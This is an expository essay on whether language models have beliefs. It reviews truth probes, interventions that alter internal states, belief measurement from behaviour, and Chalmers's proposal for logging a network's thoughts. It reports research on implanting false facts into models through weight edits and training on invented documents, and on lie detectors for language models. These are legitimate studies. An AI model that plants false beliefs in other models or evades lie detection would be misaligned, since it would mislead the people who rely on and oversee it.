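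As it stands, Nilsson's definition does not apply to a trained language model. It requires sentences in memory whose models amount to the designer's best guess about the world. The network's weights are not sentences, and its developers have no opinion on most of the questions it can answer. We can't treat the training texts as the knowledge base either, because they include novels, lies and both sides of many disputes, so taken together they have no model.

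Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, warn against relying on the answers a language model gives when asked what it believes. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with great confidence, and training rewards a reasonable-sounding answer about beliefs whether or not it reflects the network's internal state. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this method doesn't suit a language model, which can't spend money. But researchers can record every number inside a language model and restart it from exactly the same state as often as they like, which they can't do with a person.

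### Reading a truth signal

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read something off a network's internal activity. To build one for truth, they feed the network statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They record the list of numbers, h, that a particular layer produces at the end of each statement, where information from all the earlier words can come together. The probe receives only this list, not the statement. A simple probe subtracts the average list μ, multiplies each remaining number by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

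p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the list had only two numbers, with h − μ = (2, −1) and w = (1, 0.5), the sum would be 1.5 and p would be about 0.82. Training chooses w so that p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. We can think of w as a direction in the space of possible lists. The further a statement's list lies in that direction, the closer p is to 1.

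In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained somewhat more complex probes on about 6,000 statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and other subjects, and tested each probe on a subject it had not been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b. Their probes classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts correctly. When they inserted "not" into such statements, accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, because it would have been wrong wherever it had been right before. So these probes were responding partly to something that stays the same when a statement is negated. Adding the original statements and 550 negated ones about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 53–60%.

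Another method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no list of true statements. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and penalises the probe by:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. But a probe can make both terms small by giving 0.97 to every statement without a "not" and 0.03 to every statement with one. Levinstein and Herrmann found probes that did almost exactly this. These probes kept both terms small but classified only 50–57% of the statements correctly.

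Later work has largely explained the trouble with negation. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found two directions that separate true statements from false ones. The first puts them on opposite sides whether or not they contain "not". The second swaps the sides for negated statements. A probe trained only on statements without "not" can't separate the two directions. Bürger and colleagues used both to classify simple statements with 94% accuracy.

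In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) then looked at every layer of four small networks. In the one they examined most closely, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onward. Yet in layers 4 to 10 it misclassified nearly all statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early layers apparently register the wording, and the network combines it with the facts only later. The 2023 failures therefore don't show that language models have no general signal for truth.

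But the signal is much less general for statements that take several steps to check. One task asks whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Poulis and colleagues measured how often a probe gives a true statement a higher score than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on this counting task scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities, which require no real counting, scored only 0.57. Probes for one-step sums likewise did badly on sums with two or three steps. This may be a limit of the probes, or the network may not have worked out the answer, like the agent that has the axioms of arithmetic but hasn't yet found the factors of 8,051. We can't tell which from this experiment, because it did not examine the networks' own answers.

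The truth direction also depends on the instructions. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the direction found without that question. Perhaps a network evaluates a statement differently, or more fully, when the task requires it.

### From a signal to a belief

Even a probe that never made a mistake might not be detecting beliefs. Researchers have to train it on statements whose truth nobody disputes, and these are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to scientists. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probe could be tracking any of these properties instead of truth. The frog example raises the same problem, because the frog's ancestors never had to distinguish flies from other small, dark, moving things.

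They also imagine someone who forecasts share prices accurately by predicting the opposite of what his uncle, who is always wrong, expects. The nephew's forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle tells him, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own forecasts. A probe might likewise extract accurate answers from a network that doesn't use them.

The same two philosophers later proposed four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, treat each as a matter of degree:

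| Standard | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions where we expect the network to know the answer | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | It fits together across negations, combinations and rewordings | It marks both a statement and its negation as true |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for different subjects | The direction for cities tells us nothing about plants |
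| Use | The network relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Reversing it makes no difference to any answer |

Coherence is the most model-theoretic of these, since it requires the sentences that a network treats as true to have a model. For degrees of belief, Herrmann and Levinstein instead require the probability axioms, which amount to spreading weights over interpretations. They also want the network to give the same answer for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". This requires knowing how the meanings of "left" and "right" are related, as well as the rules for "not" and "and". They don't expect perfect coherence, since people don't achieve it either.

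However, coherence is compatible with any consistent view of the world. If w is a possible world in which Paris is in Italy, then "true in w" is a coherent property of sentences. The standard of accuracy excludes this property by comparing the network's state with the actual world. That comparison requires sentences with a settled interpretation. Here English speakers have settled the interpretation, whereas Nilsson gave that job to the designer. Researchers mark "Paris is in France" as true because of what these words mean in English. They can then test whether the network treats the sentence as true, but they take for granted what the sentence is about.

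The use requirement concerns functional role, and it excludes the nephew's forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity, by contrast, a pragmatic requirement, because a network could track the truth about cities and plants in unrelated ways, and its beliefs would only be harder for us to read. Uniformity is therefore better evidence about our methods than about whether the network has beliefs.

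### Changing a state to change the answer

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering that state and seeing what happens. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the beginning of a sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

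To find out, they built a simpler stand-in for parts of the network, made of 30 million "features". Few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital. The researchers traced how features influenced one another and found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to "Austin". They then intervened in the original network:

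- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the network named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it continue with something that was not a capital.
- Suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California made it answer "Sacramento".

The last result is hard to explain if the network only recalls a stored sentence about Dallas. The intermediate state has the role that Texas should have in an inference, since changing that state changes the conclusion to match. This is much like the painting robot's deduction of Box(G17), except that the network writes down no intermediate sentence.

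Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that works alongside the two steps, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Texas features stand for the state of Texas, not for the claim that Dallas is in it, so they are not a belief by themselves. We infer that claim from how the network gets from Dallas to Texas.

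An earlier experiment comes closer to identifying a whole belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the board position from its internal activity. When they changed the internal state for "there is a black tile on e4" to the state for a white tile there, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. So the original state carried the information that there was a black tile on e4, and the network used that information to choose its moves.

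### How deep does an implanted belief go?

Researchers can also change what a network has learned. In a case Chalmers discusses, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered part of a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The network then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But in later tests, it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The result looks more like a habit of following certain words with others than a belief about the tower.

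Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how to tell the difference. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events too recent to be in the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others contradicted minor facts, technical knowledge or basic science. The most extreme was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods of implanting the facts: a persuasive instruction in the prompt, a direct edit of the weights, and training on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the false fact for granted.

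They tested each implanted fact in three ways. The first was generality. A network that believes cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, should also use 450°F when it writes software for an oven or estimates what a bakery spends on equipment. The second was robustness. The researchers told the network that someone had trained it on something false and asked it to answer from first principles, and they had another language model argue against the fact over four turns. Finally, they applied a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. The results were roughly these:

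| Method | Uses the fact in related tasks | Keeps it when challenged | Probe classifies it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Direct edit | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Training on documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

Even training on documents often failed when the facts were most absurd. One network used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Lewis similarly used his beliefs about Nassau Street separately, on different occasions. A single yes or no answer to whether the network believes in the law would be misleading.

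Longer reasoning made little difference. Another network, Qwen3-32B, kept its implanted facts when the researchers had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering. Its reasoning sometimes included the fact that recipes commonly use 350°F, but it still gave 450°F.

The second test measures how firmly a network holds a belief, not whether it has one. Someone who accepts a false report and later gives it up after hearing a good argument did believe it in the meantime. Holding on to a belief against good arguments can also be a fault. Slocum and colleagues are therefore right to speak of the *depth* of a belief, and failing this test alone doesn't show that a prompted network was only pretending. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) narrows the gap between the two methods by training a network to treat as fact whatever a special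 section of the prompt states. This produces stronger beliefs than an ordinary prompt, though they still give way when someone keeps arguing.

Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller network and trained probes to pick out the false ones. The probes identified most of them, but missed all the false facts about very recent events and three of the five about slightly older ones. Their success may not mean that the network secretly disbelieved the facts they identified. One of the probes relied partly on how "normal" a statement was, and the invented documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do. That probe may have been partly detecting surprise, and a person can remember that a fact was surprising and still believe it.

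### One degree of belief behind many answers

It looks possible to find stable beliefs in recent language models from their behaviour alone, though Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could do this with a language model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas, with 16 different questions about each case. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf (one of whom is secretly the werewolf), and pairs of conditions in social science experiments. Some questions were about how probable something was. Others called for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, and many of these specified the stakes.

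Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. If τ is the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile, one version of their formula for the chance of a "yes" is:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β (logit z − logit τ), where logit x = ln(x / (1 − x))

The number β measures how sharply decisions depend on the belief, and α measures any general leaning towards yes or no. Suppose a bet wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, so τ is 1/3. With α = 0 and β = 3, a network with z = 0.5 accepts the bet about 89% of the time, and one with z = 0.2 accepts it about 11% of the time.

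The researchers estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable networks, the predictions ordered 80–95% of pairs of answers correctly. The predictions remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula in two areas and applied it to the third, or fitted it to two ways of describing the stakes and applied it to another. A network's stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. Weaker networks did much worse, and their answers often required better odds when the researchers described a decision as a bet.

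The main difficulty with Savage's method is that different beliefs and values can explain the same choices. Smolin and Wilder avoid this by stating the payoffs in the prompt, much as Richens and colleagues gave their agents goals. This requires assuming that the network follows the instructions, but the most capable networks mostly acted at the thresholds the instructions implied.

Still, z is a degree of belief in one claim, and the method doesn't require degrees of belief in different claims to be consistent. In Werewolf, for instance, the probabilities that each player is the werewolf should add up to 1, but a network could pass the test even if they don't. The researchers also choose which claim z is about. If doctors order the same medical test for patients with a different illness, we would need to ask further questions to learn which illness the network's belief is about.

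### Chalmers's log of thoughts

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argues that we should interpret networks in terms of their propositional attitudes, covering more than one claim at a time and including desires and intentions as well as beliefs. A propositional attitude is an attitude towards a proposition, such as believing that *it is hot outside*. Finding the concepts in a network isn't enough, because a network whose features for "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. And if it represents that a war has broken out, we need to know whether it believes this or wants it.

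Chalmers's goal is "thought logging", a system that records a network's attitudes as they change. In a game of chess, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time. He locates these in the network's activity, while its standing beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, are in its weights.

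Existing methods produce only fragments of such a log. In work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, one probe finds people's names in a network's activity, another finds countries, and a third determines which name belongs with which country. Together they can produce LivesIn(Greg, Italy), which has the structure of a sentence of logic, with a predicate and two names, although nobody put it into the network in that form. But researchers must choose the names and predicates in advance, so the method can't reveal a thought they didn't expect. The reasoning that some language models write out is not a reliable log either, because it often doesn't match the process that produced the answer.

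To infer attitudes from the numbers inside a model, we also need a theory of what gives internal states their content, which Chalmers calls psychosemantics. He observes that most such theories appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. He thinks information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition and democracy, and that use often leaves content indeterminate, so a good theory will probably need both. Nobody has a complete theory yet. Probes rely mainly on information, while interventions rely mainly on use, and the Othello experiment is persuasive because it combined the two methods.

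The theory may also need facts from outside the network. Putnam's Twin Earth argument implies that identical networks on Earth and Twin Earth would have different beliefs when they process the word "water". Chalmers suggests either including facts about the surroundings or recording a narrower content, such as "the clear liquid around here". The narrower content is usually enough to predict what a network will do.

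Each entry in the log would still have to state a proposition. Chalmers uses a format from Lewis, in which someone believes a proposition, expressed by a sentence of our language, to a certain degree at a certain time. So a reader can understand the log only by knowing what would make such sentences true. Some of a network's propositions might need new notation. Chalmers also allows contents that aren't built like sentences, such as maps, which we can describe by sets of possible worlds.

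He avoids the question of whether networks have minds by widening the notion of an attitude. In his generalised sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. Engineers can therefore proceed without answering that question, but an entry in the log doesn't show that the network believes anything in the fuller sense in which people do.

### Whose beliefs are they?

Some critics deny that a language model has any beliefs to log. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch together forms of words without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued a year later that a bare language model only predicts sequences of words, and that saying it knows something is like saying Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution favours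 creatures that reproduce, and true beliefs help some of them do so. Likewise, a network might predict text better by keeping track of what is true.

The reply shows only that such a network is possible. The Dallas experiment shows that at least one network combines facts in a way an encyclopaedia can't, since changing "Texas" to "California" in one encyclopaedia article doesn't change the conclusion of another. Shanahan could accept this and still insist that belief also requires being able to check what one says against the world. By that standard, a language model that can only continue a text has at most part of what belief requires.

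Another sceptical view is that the text expresses beliefs, but not the network's own. Much of the text that networks learn from was written by people with different opinions or consists of words given to fictional characters. Representing what a flat-earther thinks helps a network predict how the flat-earther's speech continues, even though the belief is false. On this view, a language model's sentences express the beliefs of whichever speaker it is simulating, as an actor's lines express a character's beliefs.

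Some networks can keep track of what a character believes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested them with stories in which two painters paint an object and a character sees only one of them do it. The character should believe that the object has the colour this painter gave it. Three networks with about 3 billion weights either failed or merely tended to name the colour mentioned last. Three with about 7 billion answered correctly whichever painter acted last.

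This complicates the use of probes, because a probe that seems to detect what is true may be detecting what the current speaker believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) lists role-play among the situations in which lie detectors for language models fail. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers to check whether networks are sincere when they deny being sentient, and found that they seem to be. But if the network is simulating an assistant, the classifiers may have found only that the assistant, as a character, believes it isn't sentient.

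The implanted facts count somewhat against a purely theatrical view. The invented documents were articles and textbook passages, not an assistant's replies, yet the assistant used their false facts in code, estimates and arguments. So what a network learns from one kind of writer can affect what it says in another role, which suggests that its roles draw on a common store of information, though each may depart from it.

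Smolin and Wilder measured how much a language model's stated probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written. They had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. With two networks and 30 cases in each area, about half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest was among answers that followed the same reasoning. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running copy of a network, with its particular text, from those of the network as a whole. A doctor deciding whether to test a patient needs to know what the copy they are using believes, while a developer deciding whether to retrain the network needs to know what its copies have in common.
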